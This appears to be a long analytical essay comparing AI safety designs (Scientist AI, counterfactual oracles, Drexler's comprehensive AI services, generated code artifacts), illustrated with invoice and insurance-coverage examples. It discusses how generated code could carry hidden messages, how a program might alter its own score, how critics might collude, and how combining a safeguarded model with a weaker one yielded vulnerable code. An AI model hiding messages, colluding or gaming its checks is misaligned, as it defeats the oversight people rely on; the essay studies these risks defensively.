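The rule is safe only when withholding an answer does no harm. If a doctor asks about an overdose and gets "noprediction", the patient may die, and Bengio and colleagues say cases like this need a separate analysis.

The rule also relies on the Predictor's estimates of the risk of its own answers. If the Predictor underestimates the harm, the scaffold will release answers that it should withhold. The safety argument is mainly about how likely training is to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm badly enough to cause a disaster.

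### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after the scaffold has filtered them, would together raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training error. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

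*R* is the share of Predictors in the worst band that are dangerous when their internal numbers are set at random, before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

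This number is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that never learned to see gradual isolation from friends as a harm might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. If 1% of Predictors had this gap, *R* would be at least 1%, and the theorem would still be true but give little reassurance. The paper's appendix concedes that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

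The argument for *C* is that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if they shared some other feature that training rewards. Researchers could look for this by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search couldn't prove it.

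### Exclusions and experiments

The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor itself acquires hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, training data that someone has selected to cause harm, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. They leave open how to define the harm, which they call very difficult, and what happens when several Predictors interact. Rubi and Johannes found that counterfactual oracles fail when they interact in this way. The risks from many individually acceptable answers might together exceed the overall limit, so developers would have to check the total separately. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

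Bengio and colleagues report no experiment on a Scientist AI Predictor, and no one else has published one so far. In late November 2026, the only experimental paper on LawZero's research page tested whether existing language models notice when researchers disturb their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first use will be to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the design but also calls for independent checks around the Predictor.

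### A program as a very long answer

The scaffold resembles the invoice workflows in which ordinary code makes bounded model calls. If the Predictor gives its probabilities in whole percentages, each answer is one of 102 options (0% to 100%, or "noprediction") and carries less than 7 bits. That is as narrow as a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, unless the system also explains its reasoning in words.

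A generated artifact is at the other extreme, because asking a model to write a program amounts to asking an oracle a question with a very long answer. A LeaPR chess predictor with 50,000 lines of code has 2 million characters if a line averages 40. Stored as plain text, they take up 16 million bits, but much of the code is predictable from what comes before. Even at only 1 bit of new information per character, the program carries 2 million bits. A low-bandwidth oracle with 1,024 options would need 200,000 answers to convey as much.

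Most of those bits are needed to do the job, but a programmer always has some freedom in naming variables, ordering functions and choosing between equivalent methods. If only 1% of the bits are free in this way, that leaves 20,000, enough for a hidden message of 2,500 characters. Software can delete comments and rename variables before anyone reads the code, which removes some of this freedom but not all.

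Smaller artifacts can carry much less information. Suppose a predictor has ten rules, each with three conditions, and the generator picks each condition from about 1,000 possibilities. Each choice carries about 10 bits, so the whole predictor carries about 300 bits. Templates like those of Trooskens and colleagues also limit the generator's choices, because people have already written most of the program.

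Even the small predictor is larger than Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow in their 5-bit example, so limited size can't be what makes it safe. Its safety has to come from inspection and testing before use. An oracle's written advice can't be checked as thoroughly, because it works by changing someone's mind and nobody can test it on that person beforehand.

The generator also gets fewer chances to influence people. A company that asks an oracle about each of its 5,000 monthly invoices gives it 60,000 chances a year, and the oracle can adapt each answer to what has happened since the last one. A generator gives one answer, the invoice program, and then has no further part in the work.

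### Scoring programs that nobody reads

Developers could train a generator in the same way as a counterfactual oracle. After an erasure, nobody would read the program, and a sealed computer would run it on secret test cases and reward the generator for correct outputs. The generator would get no reward for programs that people read or use, so it would have nothing to gain from code that impresses reviewers or changes the business in its favour.

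Erasure causes much less delay for programs than for forecasts. A forecast of a share price takes three months to score, while a set of tests might take ten seconds, so developers could score 1,000 programs in under three hours. They could also ask for a replacement program straight away, because reading it wouldn't change the correct answers to a fixed set of tests, whereas reading a second forecast can change the price that the first one was predicting.

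The scoring is riskier, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system that scores it, which is plausible when the system only subtracts one number from another. But a sealed computer has to run the program, and the program might alter its own score.

The reward also depends only on the behaviour that the tests check. Two invoice programs could be identical except that one approves every bill from a certain supplier after a certain date. If no test includes a bill from that supplier after that date, both programs get the same score, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the generator from adding the extra rule. Reviewers might catch the rule because it would be visible in the code, but the erasure scheme wouldn't help them.

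Consequence-invariance matters after deployment too. Suppose a phone company uses a rule that predicts which customers will leave, and stops offering those customers discounts because they seem lost already. More of them then leave, which makes the rule look accurate. A fixed rule can't learn to exploit this. But if the company tries five rules for a year and keeps the one with the best record, it may pick the rule that drove away the most customers. To avoid this, the company could compare the rules on records from before it used any of them, or on a group of customers whose treatment doesn't depend on the predictions.

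## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one agent

An oracle is a single system, whereas comprehensive AI services (CAIS) would spread general ability across many systems, so that no single one needs all of it. Drexler reached this idea by starting with something people want done, such as a good translation, and asking what could do it, rather than taking the usual approach of imagining a very intelligent machine and asking how it would behave. A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program.

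In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, which promoted manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves. In both cases, the product doesn't have to contain the means of making it.

### How a collection can be general

A general AI must handle tasks that its makers never planned for. Drexler's collection of services can do this because one of its services is developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. Some services would interpret the request and ask the staff questions, while others would design, build and test the scheduler. The finished product would only schedule operations. Drexler intends "comprehensive" in CAIS to cover as much as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

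AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing chips and writing benchmarks, so services can take it over piece by piece. When Drexler wrote the report, researchers already used automated search to find better designs for neural networks, although people still decided where to search. Each improvement can speed up the next round of research. Progress could therefore accelerate greatly without the self-rewriting system that earlier accounts of an "intelligence explosion" commonly assumed.

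Finished services don't have to keep learning either. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve hard problems, and software can separate learning from skill completely. A company that makes self-driving cars can collect driving data from its whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out. Each car then runs a fixed program until the next update.

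### Translation as the model case

Translation, Drexler's example of a bounded goal, also shows how a system could have broad knowledge and still do a narrow task. An excellent translator needs to know about psychology, history, chemistry and many other subjects, but it applies that knowledge to translating the text it is given.

The training examples, the measure of quality and the limits on computing power together determine what a translation system learns to do, so nobody has to define translation formally to keep the system within its job. Drexler compares this to engineering a racing car, which has no room for a busload of passengers because every part is designed for speed.

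One of his examples was also a hint of a different future, in which a single model does many specialised jobs. A Google system with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs almost as well as the best systems that each handled one pair, and it was no larger than those systems.

Drexler also argues that a collection of services isn't automatically a single agent. Even if every service pursues a goal rationally, the collection needn't have a goal of its own, just as competing firms don't share one. A client can ask one service to criticise another's work, which would make little sense if both were parts of the same agent. But he accepts that people could choose to combine services into an agent.

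### Advice that doesn't aim at its own acceptance

An oracle could give advice that works by manipulating people. Drexler argues that whether this happens depends on what developers optimise. Suppose a client follows the advice with probability *p*, and the result is worth *V* if they follow it and nothing if they don't. An adviser rewarded for results then tries to maximise *p* × *V*.

Suppose a company could follow a sound plan worth $10 million or a flashier one worth $7 million. The managers would accept the sound plan half the time and the flashy one 90% of the time. The sound plan then scores $5 million on average and the flashy one $6.3 million, so the adviser recommends the flashy one. The adviser could raise its score further by exaggerating the benefits. Drexler would have developers optimise only *V*, the expected result if the client follows the advice. The sound plan then scores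 $10 million and the flashy one $7 million, and persuasion adds nothing to either score.

An adviser could also present several options with different costs, benefits and risks. It would drop any option that was worse than another in every respect and let the client choose among the rest.

The arithmetic is right, but *V* is hard to measure. If developers estimate it from clients who followed the advice, an adviser on opening restaurants could improve its record by discouraging everyone except experienced cooks. Its clients would succeed more often because they were more experienced, even though the advice was no better. Rewarding *V* also breaks Scientist AI's rule of consequence-invariance, so a self-fulfilling share tip would still earn a reward.

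Drexler also worries that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones, much as false news can attract more attention than true news.

### Design without a designing agent

Engineering design looks like a job for an agent, since it requires conversation, creative search and a detailed model of the world. Drexler divides it into these services:

1. A conversational service turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description.
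2. Another service turns the description into technical requirements and revises them with the client.
3. A search service generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements.
4. Screening services compare the best candidates and look for risks before anyone builds one.

A separate development process improves these services using experience from finished projects. No service has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Clients are involved in the work, and any time this adds is useful because finding out what the client wants is part of designing.

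The division works best when a simulation can score the designs, as with an aircraft wing. To plan how to reorganise a country's banks, the search service would need to predict how millions of people would react, and a plan that misleads them might score well. The service could therefore produce a manipulative plan even though it would stop once the plan was finished.

### Why collusion might be fragile

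Clients could ask other services to check the plan, as long as the checkers didn't collude with the planner. Drexler thinks that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, have the same objectives and can observe one another's actions over many rounds. To prevent it, he recommends having many different systems propose answers and rewarding others, which have different information, for finding flaws. Each system would start every round from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier rounds, so that cooperation couldn't build up over time.

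A single honest critic could expose a misleading answer, so having more critics helps. If each of ten critics independently had a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten stayed silent would be about 35%. With 50 critics, it would be about 0.5%.

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the critics are independent. Fifty critics built from the same language model might all miss the same flaw, even without colluding. Even when a critic does object, someone still has to judge whether the objection is right.

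Drexler considers a harder case in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence and decide to cooperate without communicating. He replies that systems this clever would also deduce that critics unlike themselves exist and that deception is risky. His reply supports making the critics as varied as possible, but it doesn't prove that they would refuse to cooperate.

### The risks Drexler concedes

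Drexler does not present CAIS as safe by default, and one of his chapters is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and would make building one easier than before. Criminals could also use these services, and legitimate uses could threaten jobs, privacy or military security. Systems could also please people while harming them. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training goals included forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations as long as possible.

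Services might also begin to act together like an agent even if nobody designed them to. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study, and he sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. He is especially concerned that people will deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Can bounded services compete with a unified system?

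Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system can do nearly everything better than people. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he thinks that later on, powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

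Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He accepts that an AGI might have parts, but thinks that requiring people to understand each part's role would make it uncompetitive. If any useful part counted as a service, the lobes of the brain would be services, and a combination of such services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

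Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the related objection in 2019 that, with enough data and computing power, a network trained directly on the final result usually beats a system that people have divided into parts. He later predicted that structured systems would be the first to do the hardest tasks, and that unified systems would then replace them on those tasks while structured systems moved on to harder ones.

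Drexler replied by email that a broad range of tasks doesn't have one final result to train on. He argued that organic chemistry and ancient Greek have little to do with each other, so a system that combines focused skills should be easier to train and more flexible. He added that any mechanism that could connect these skills inside an agent could also connect separate services. Shah granted that structured systems would handle unfamiliar situations better. But he expected that the more closely developers connected the services, the harder it would be to tell what information each one had, and some of the safety advantage would disappear.

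### Does an automated manager make the collection an agent?

A person or an automated manager has to choose services for each new task and combine their results. Ngo thinks that an automated manager would need broad knowledge and great skill at planning, and that its training might have to cover projects of any length. If it also had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the manager into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether bounded services can compete with a single agent.

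Ngo also describes how a company might create such a manager gradually. Once its chief executive could no longer improve on the AI's strategic advice, the company would have little reason to keep them. It might then merge its systems and give the result an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Elsewhere in his report, though, Drexler argues that senior decision-makers will probably keep [strategic choices](#) for themselves.

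Shah suggested a pair of services as a test case. One spends an hour producing a plan, and the other carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. At first he thought the pair would be generally intelligent without having the usual reasons to seek power. Another researcher objected that a plan to cure cancer could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah agreed, and said the dangerous aims would then be in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt this would be easier to deal with, but couldn't say exactly why.

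If one service writes a plan and another carries it out, people can read the plan and intervene before it runs, provided they keep that step and can understand what they read. A company in a hurry can remove the step, and the two services together are then an agent for as long as the plan runs, even if neither would be one alone.

### What large language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. Its author had come away from the report picturing a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy.

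In 2023, Drexler reviewed his forecasts and thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He replied that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can turn a general model into a translator with some extra training, or just with instructions.

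He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because they had made general agents easier to build than he had expected. A language model may have no goals of its own, but it can imitate a system that does, including one that plans to conquer the world. He still saw little value in AGI agents but thought that people would probably build them.

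His forecast of how AI would improve was largely accurate. Developers mostly improve models through central training and then release fixed versions. By 2023, language models were also generating training data for other models and judging those models' answers, but no single model was rewriting itself.

Drexler's 2019 forecast did worse on specialisation and on demand for agents, which many large businesses now use. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought that AI was moving toward one huge, unified system and away from the millions of separate AIs Drexler had predicted. Current products combine the two, since the same model may do many jobs under different instructions. That makes the boundaries between services weaker than the ones Drexler described. A general model told to translate may still be able to write malicious software, which a network trained only on translation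 can't do.

Drexler's recent writing puts more emphasis on how people organise AI systems. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes models that direct specialised agents, and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. Such a model is close to the manager that worried Ngo. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and says that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without agents that pursue their own agendas. Drexler also argued in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in January 2025 that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe, but won't have to trust it.

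In the discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader called Drexler's record of long-term prediction extremely poor. Another replied that he now rarely predicts when technologies will arrive, and that people should read him to learn what is possible. CAIS, too, has held up better as an account of what is possible than as a forecast. Ngo valued it most as a research agenda, and developers can still build systems from bounded parts even though many companies have chosen agents.

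### Limiting a part or reading it

Writing an artifact is a development service in Drexler's sense, and the generated artifact is another service. But the artifact must be readable, whereas Drexler expects many services to remain opaque and wants developers to control them from outside.

He describes several ways to do this. Developers can withhold information, since a system usually can't use facts it never receives. A system could learn all of physics and still be unable to work out what a Wikipedia article says. Developers can also give a network access to an outside tool, such as a route planner, during training. Training then puts little pressure on the network to develop the same ability internally, and people can see each time it uses the tool. Finally, they can monitor which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would use services for preparing and delivering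 food, but a request about making nerve poisons should trigger a warning.

Suppose a small neural network decides whether to pay each invoice. It receives a scanned page, returns either "pay" or "ask a clerk", and has no internet connection. These limits guarantee that it can't email a supplier or copy itself to another computer, even if nobody understands its weights. But the network could still have learned to approve every bill from one supplier after a certain date. The limits wouldn't help a reviewer discover that rule, whereas the reviewer could find it in readable code.

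Developers could look for the same flaw in the network by training a second network to detect whether the first one's internal numbers represent the date. Drexler notes that this method can fail if a system deliberately hides information. Even if it works, it shows only that the network represents the date, as almost any system that reads invoices would.

Outside limits work even where nobody has found a readable program, as with recognising faces. They also help with artifacts. A program that never receives customers' ages can't use them directly, and reviewers can confirm this from the list of inputs without reading the rest. The program might still estimate age from other data, such as how long someone has had an account. Drexler acknowledges this kind of leak, saying that inference can blur the limits of a system's knowledge.

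The invoice workflows that Trooskens and colleagues tested combine the two approaches by placing bounded calls to an opaque model inside readable code. Like Ngo's manager, the code determines which service runs next, but it can't develop goals of its own because it follows a fixed list of steps. This addresses Ngo's worry only where someone can write the steps in advance, so it doesn't help with an automated chief executive.

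Drexler had already considered how to get a safe product from an unsafe source. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he looked for ways to use superintelligent problem-solving safely if it arrived before people were ready to manage superintelligent agents. In 2019 he suggested that developers could use even a risky, opaque system to produce compact ones that could still learn but lacked the knowledge, skills and goals of a dangerous agent. Skalse's proposal has the same structure, with a program in place of the compact system. However, Skalse relies on people reading the program to make it safe, rather than on what the program lacks.

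Neither method automatically covers what happens when many products interact. Suppose one bookshop's program always sets a price 5% above its rival's, and the rival's program always sets one 1% below the first shop's. Each program is a single line that anyone can understand. But each time both programs run, the price rises by about 4%, because 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395. After 100 rounds, the book costs about 48 times its original price. A reviewer who saw both programs could quickly predict this, but the shops are competitors and probably wouldn't show each other their code.

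## One task handled under each proposal

Deciding whether a health insurer should cover a drug is a useful task for comparing the proposals, because it combines a short rule with messy medical notes, and a mistake can cost someone a treatment. In the United States, doctors often need an insurer's permission before a patient starts an expensive drug, a process known as prior authorization. Trooskens and colleagues work through one such decision in an appendix. It concerns GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and also cause weight loss, and the rule has three parts:

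- Approve the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes.
- Otherwise, approve it if the patient's body-mass index (BMI) is 30 or more and an earlier treatment has failed.
- Otherwise, deny it.

Suppose a woman without diabetes has a BMI of 32. She took a cheaper drug for six months without losing weight, and stopped 14 months ago. Her doctor requests a GLP-1 drug and sends the insurer a summary of her chart. She qualifies under the rule.

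### The same patient under five designs

With a tool AI, a nurse at the insurer opens the request and sees three options: approve, deny or ask for more records. Next to each option, the software displays the relevant passages from the chart. The nurse reads the line about the cheaper drug and approves the request.

Insurers already use similar software. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report on private insurers in the Medicare programme for older people, describes a UnitedHealthcare tool that pointed reviewers to the main evidence in a file and cut review times by six to ten minutes. When the company tested another model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests, although people still made the final decisions. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviews had missed. Even if that is right,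 such a tool can change what people decide.

An oracle would answer a single question, such as whether this patient meets the coverage rule, with a probability. The nurse would still make the decision. To train the oracle by erasure, the insurer could hide 1 in 100 of its answers and score each hidden answer against the decision of doctors who never saw it. With 1,000 requests a month, the doctors would decide about ten cases.

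An honest oracle doesn't protect patients from an insurer that asks which of them would accept a denial without appealing, and then denies their requests. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials would lead to appeals. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but the same forecast could be used to deny requests from patients who are unlikely to appeal.

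Under CAIS, one service would read the chart, another would apply the rule, and a third would check for anything the first had missed. If the third found that the summary gave no date for the earlier treatment, a fourth could request the date from the clinic. Each service would start the next patient's case with no memory of this one.

The generated artifact is about 25 lines of code. A bounded model call reads the chart and fills in four fields: whether the woman has type 2 diabetes, her BMI, whether an earlier treatment failed, and her A1C, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels. If the A1C is outside 3 to 20, the code sends the case to a person. Otherwise it applies the rule and approves her request.

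The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the published code omits it. The code does check the A1C, even though the rule doesn't use it. The BMI can decide the case, so if the model misread 23.4 as 234, a patient with a failed treatment would be approved by mistake. Anyone who compares the code with the specification can find the omission in a few minutes, but test cases would miss it unless they included a BMI outside that range.

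An insurer might instruct a general agent to handle drug requests and keep spending within budget. The agent could search pharmacy records for the woman's earlier prescription, email the clinic for the missing date, approve the request and save a note that this clinic replies slowly. This initiative would help patients with incomplete charts. But if slow clinics tend to give up when asked for more paperwork, the agent could also use its notes to reduce spending by asking those clinics for more paperwork. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly describes agentic systems as accumulating experience over long periods and making trade-offs between vague or conflicting goals.

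### The five questions answered

| Question | Tool AI | Oracle | Services | Artifact | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is deployed? | A model and a display | A model that returns answers | Several models and programs | Short code with one bounded model call | A frontier model with tools and memory |
| What does it optimise, and for how long? | The ranking of options for one request | The accuracy of one answer | Each service's task, for one request | Nothing; it applies a fixed rule | Its assigned goal, across all requests |
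| Who carries out the actions? | The nurse | The nurse | Services, with whatever approvals the insurer requires | The program | The agent |
| Who can change it? | Its developer | Its developer | The developer of each service | Programmers, by editing the code | Its developer, and the agent through its notes |
| What capable system must exist behind it? | The deployed model | The deployed model | Services that build the others | A generator, plus a model to read charts | The deployed model |

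Nothing in the first four designs would lead a system to treat this woman's case differently for the sake of a later one. Their outputs are also narrow: a set of options, an answer, a completed form or a decision. A model inside a tool or an oracle might still have tendencies from its training, but it has no memory that would let it carry a plan from one patient to the next.

The proposals differ in who acts and in what people can check beforehand. As with invoices, the nurse can stop a single mistake by the tool or the oracle, but only the artifact lets a regulator or a patients' group read the decision rule before the insurer uses it.

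The designs also differ in whether their behaviour can change between reviews. The company that supplies a tool's model may replace it with a new version, and even the same version can give different answers to the same input. In the function-calling test by Trooskens and colleagues, repeated runs of the generated code always gave identical results, compared with 95% of the time for the model alone. If coverage decisions varied as much, about 50 of 1,000 patients could get a different answer on a second try. The artifact's rule doesn't vary this way, but its reading of the chart still can because it depends on a model.

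### How an aim can return

An insurer could deploy only bounded parts and still end up with a system that pursues an aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test for this. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn about the change.

In their example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to look for cheese and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change will go left instead, so it counts as an agent. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

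A thermostat isn't an agent by this test either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that creates it as an agent. Similarly, the coverage program would keep applying the same rule if denials became more expensive than approvals. Whether an aim has returned depends on how the system around the program would respond to such a change.

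An aim can return through stored information. Suppose a programmer adds a running total of the month's spending, and the code puts BMI cases in a slower queue once the total passes a limit. Two identical patients may then wait different lengths of time because one applied on the 3rd and the other on the 28th. Each approval can now affect how long later patients wait, and a reviewer needs both the code and the stored total to predict how a case will be handled.

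A scheduler that connects several programs can have a similar effect. Suppose one program prompts clinics for missing documents, and another closes a request if the clinic doesn't reply within 14 days. The scheduler sends more requests through whichever process cost least last month. Closed requests cost nothing, so it sends more and more patients through the paperwork process. Spending falls even though none of the programs has a rule for denying valid requests. The scheduler only compares costs, unlike the automated manager with goals of its own that Ngo worried about.

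*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives an example from machine learning, in which an "actor" chooses only the next move and a "critic" only estimates how promising a situation is. Together they can learn to plan far ahead, because the actor learns to prefer moves that lead to situations the critic rates highly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues more generally that interactions can give a system much more agency than any of its parts has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills.

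The evidence for accidental agency of this kind is still thin. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls its discussion quite speculative and gives no example of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent. It does describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately combined two models, a capable one with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts. When the researchers divided the work between them, the models together succeeded 43% of the time. This shows that limiting each model may not limit the combined system, but the researchers supplied the goal, so it did not arise by accident.

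Bounded model calls are another weak point. The woman's approval depends on whether the model marks her earlier treatment as a failure, which it has to infer if the chart records that she "stopped after six months". As with a misread invoice total, the code can't detect a wrong answer in the right format. Trooskens and colleagues didn't measure how such errors might change over long periods of use.

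### A loop that ends by denying valid claims

Trooskens and colleagues also suggest monitoring programs in use and having the generator rewrite any section that performs badly, which they call an "evolutionary system". They intend to measure performance by accuracy, but a company could choose a different measure.

Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests a month for the drug. Of these, 300 are from people with diabetes, 300 are from people who qualify through their BMI and a failed treatment, and 400 are from people who don't qualify. Each approval costs $6,000 a year. Every month, the generator writes several new versions of the program, and software tests them on 500 old cases in the same proportions. It discards versions with less than 96% accuracy and deploys whichever of the rest has the lowest payouts:

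1. Version 1.0 follows the rule and gets all 500 test cases right.
2. Version 1.1 counts a failed treatment only if it ended within the past 12 months. It wrongly denies 15 test cases, so its accuracy is 97% and it passes. In use, it denies 30 valid requests a month, including the woman's. Three of these patients appeal and win. The other 27 denials save the insurer $162,000 a year, so the software keeps this version.
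3. To keep the tests up to date, the software replaces the old answers with the decisions of the current program. The 15 errors now count as correct, and version 1.1 scores 100%.
4. Version 1.2 adds another condition, such as a BMI measurement from the past 30 days. It gets 15 more cases wrong, scores 97% and passes, and the cycle continues.

After four rounds like this, the program denies 120 of the 300 valid BMI requests each month. Every new version passed its test with 97%, but the latest would score only 88% against the original answers.

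The aim is in the software that selects the version with the lowest payouts. None of the versions has an aim, and the generator doesn't need one. If the insurer were fined $20,000 for each denial, and the software counted fines as payouts, it would start selecting versions that approved more requests, though each version would behave as before. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the loop, but not the program, is therefore an agent. Drexler calls system-level tendencies like this "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow toward light, and warns against treating them as a will.

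Hiding patient records from the generator, as the design in *Metadata-Driven AI* does, wouldn't prevent this, because the selection software can push the program in the same direction using only the total payouts.

### Where a reviewer would see it

A reviewer could find the problem before the first wrongful denial by reading the selection software, which ranks versions by payouts. They could next find it in the edit that creates version 1.1, which adds a 12-month limit that isn't in the insurer's coverage rule. Later, anyone who had kept the original test answers could test the current version against them and see the drop to 88%.

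The woman's own records would show much less. The published program gives the same reason for every denial, "Does not meet criteria". Its log entry contains the decision and a version number but not the four fields, so an auditor couldn't tell from the log which condition she had failed. The version number is typed into the code as "v1.0", so later versions would log the same number unless someone changed it.

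An insurer's overall denial rate can barely change while its rate for one type of care rises sharply. UnitedHealthcare's overall rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022, while its rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did not establish how much software contributed to the increase. Its staff recommended that regulators collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump.

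Some parts of the loop already exist. In 2019, the insurer CVS tested a model for automatically approving inpatient care, with one setting to maximise savings and another to maximise automatic approvals. CVS counted an approval as a mistake if staff thought the request should have been denied. The savings setting made mistakes on 1.5% of requests from the company's Medicare members and saved about $3.6 million. The other setting made mistakes on 2.1% and lost more than $400,000. CVS did not use the model to decide admissions during the years the Senate staff studied, but the test shows how a small change in a threshold can look like a large financial loss.

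A Medicare pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, pays technology companies a share of the spending they avert by denying requests for certain procedures. The companies may use AI, though not necessarily generated programs. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes several safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, the agency audits decisions, and a company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal. The appeal rule works only when patients appeal. If only 3 of 30 wrongly denied patients appealed and won, a company would keep its payments for the other 27 unless a clinician or an auditor caught the errors.

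Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the agency questioned one contractor's pattern of denials in March. The agency's letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. A study summarised by Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, found that use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states in the first six months, and use of other targeted services by about 20%. Most of these services have little medical value, so the fall may be what the pilot intended. A loop that measures only payouts can't distinguish refusals of useless treatments from refusals of necessary ones, because both reduce payouts.

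An insurer could still use a generator to improve its program if it selected versions for accuracy and changed the test answers only when the coverage rule changed. A person would also have to compare each new version with that rule before release, which would limit how often the program could change.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Suppose approvals at one clinic triple in two months, and the insurer wants to know why. The cause might be fraud, a new specialist or an error in how the model reads that clinic's charts. Each finding affects what to check next, so nobody can write out the whole investigation as a program beforehand.

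The coverage program can't do this job, although a generator could write small programs for parts of it, such as finding charts with identical wording. A tool AI could suggest steps one at a time for an investigator to carry out. At 15 minutes per step, a 40-step investigation would take the investigator ten hours.

An oracle could estimate how likely each explanation is, and the investigator could use the estimates to decide where to look. Training the oracle by erasure would be hard because the true cause might never be discovered. Separate services could search records and compare charts, with the investigator choosing which to use next. If an automated manager made that choice instead, the manager and services together would amount to an agent.

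A general agent could carry out the whole investigation by itself, and Trooskens and colleagues recommend one for this kind of task. The insurer could give it a read-only copy of the records, stop it after a day and then delete its memory. It might discover that the clinic pastes the same sentence about a failed treatment into every chart. A generator could then write a check for repeated sentences, and staff could read that check before using it on any patient's request.

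## Whether competition pushes artifacts back toward agents

An insurer that already runs an agent to investigate clinics may be tempted to let the same agent decide drug requests. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that competition makes this kind of temptation hard to resist. The essay is about tool AI, but both of its arguments are also relevant to artifacts. The economic argument is that agents get more done because they don't wait for people. The other is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from.

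### A reviewer who takes half the time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

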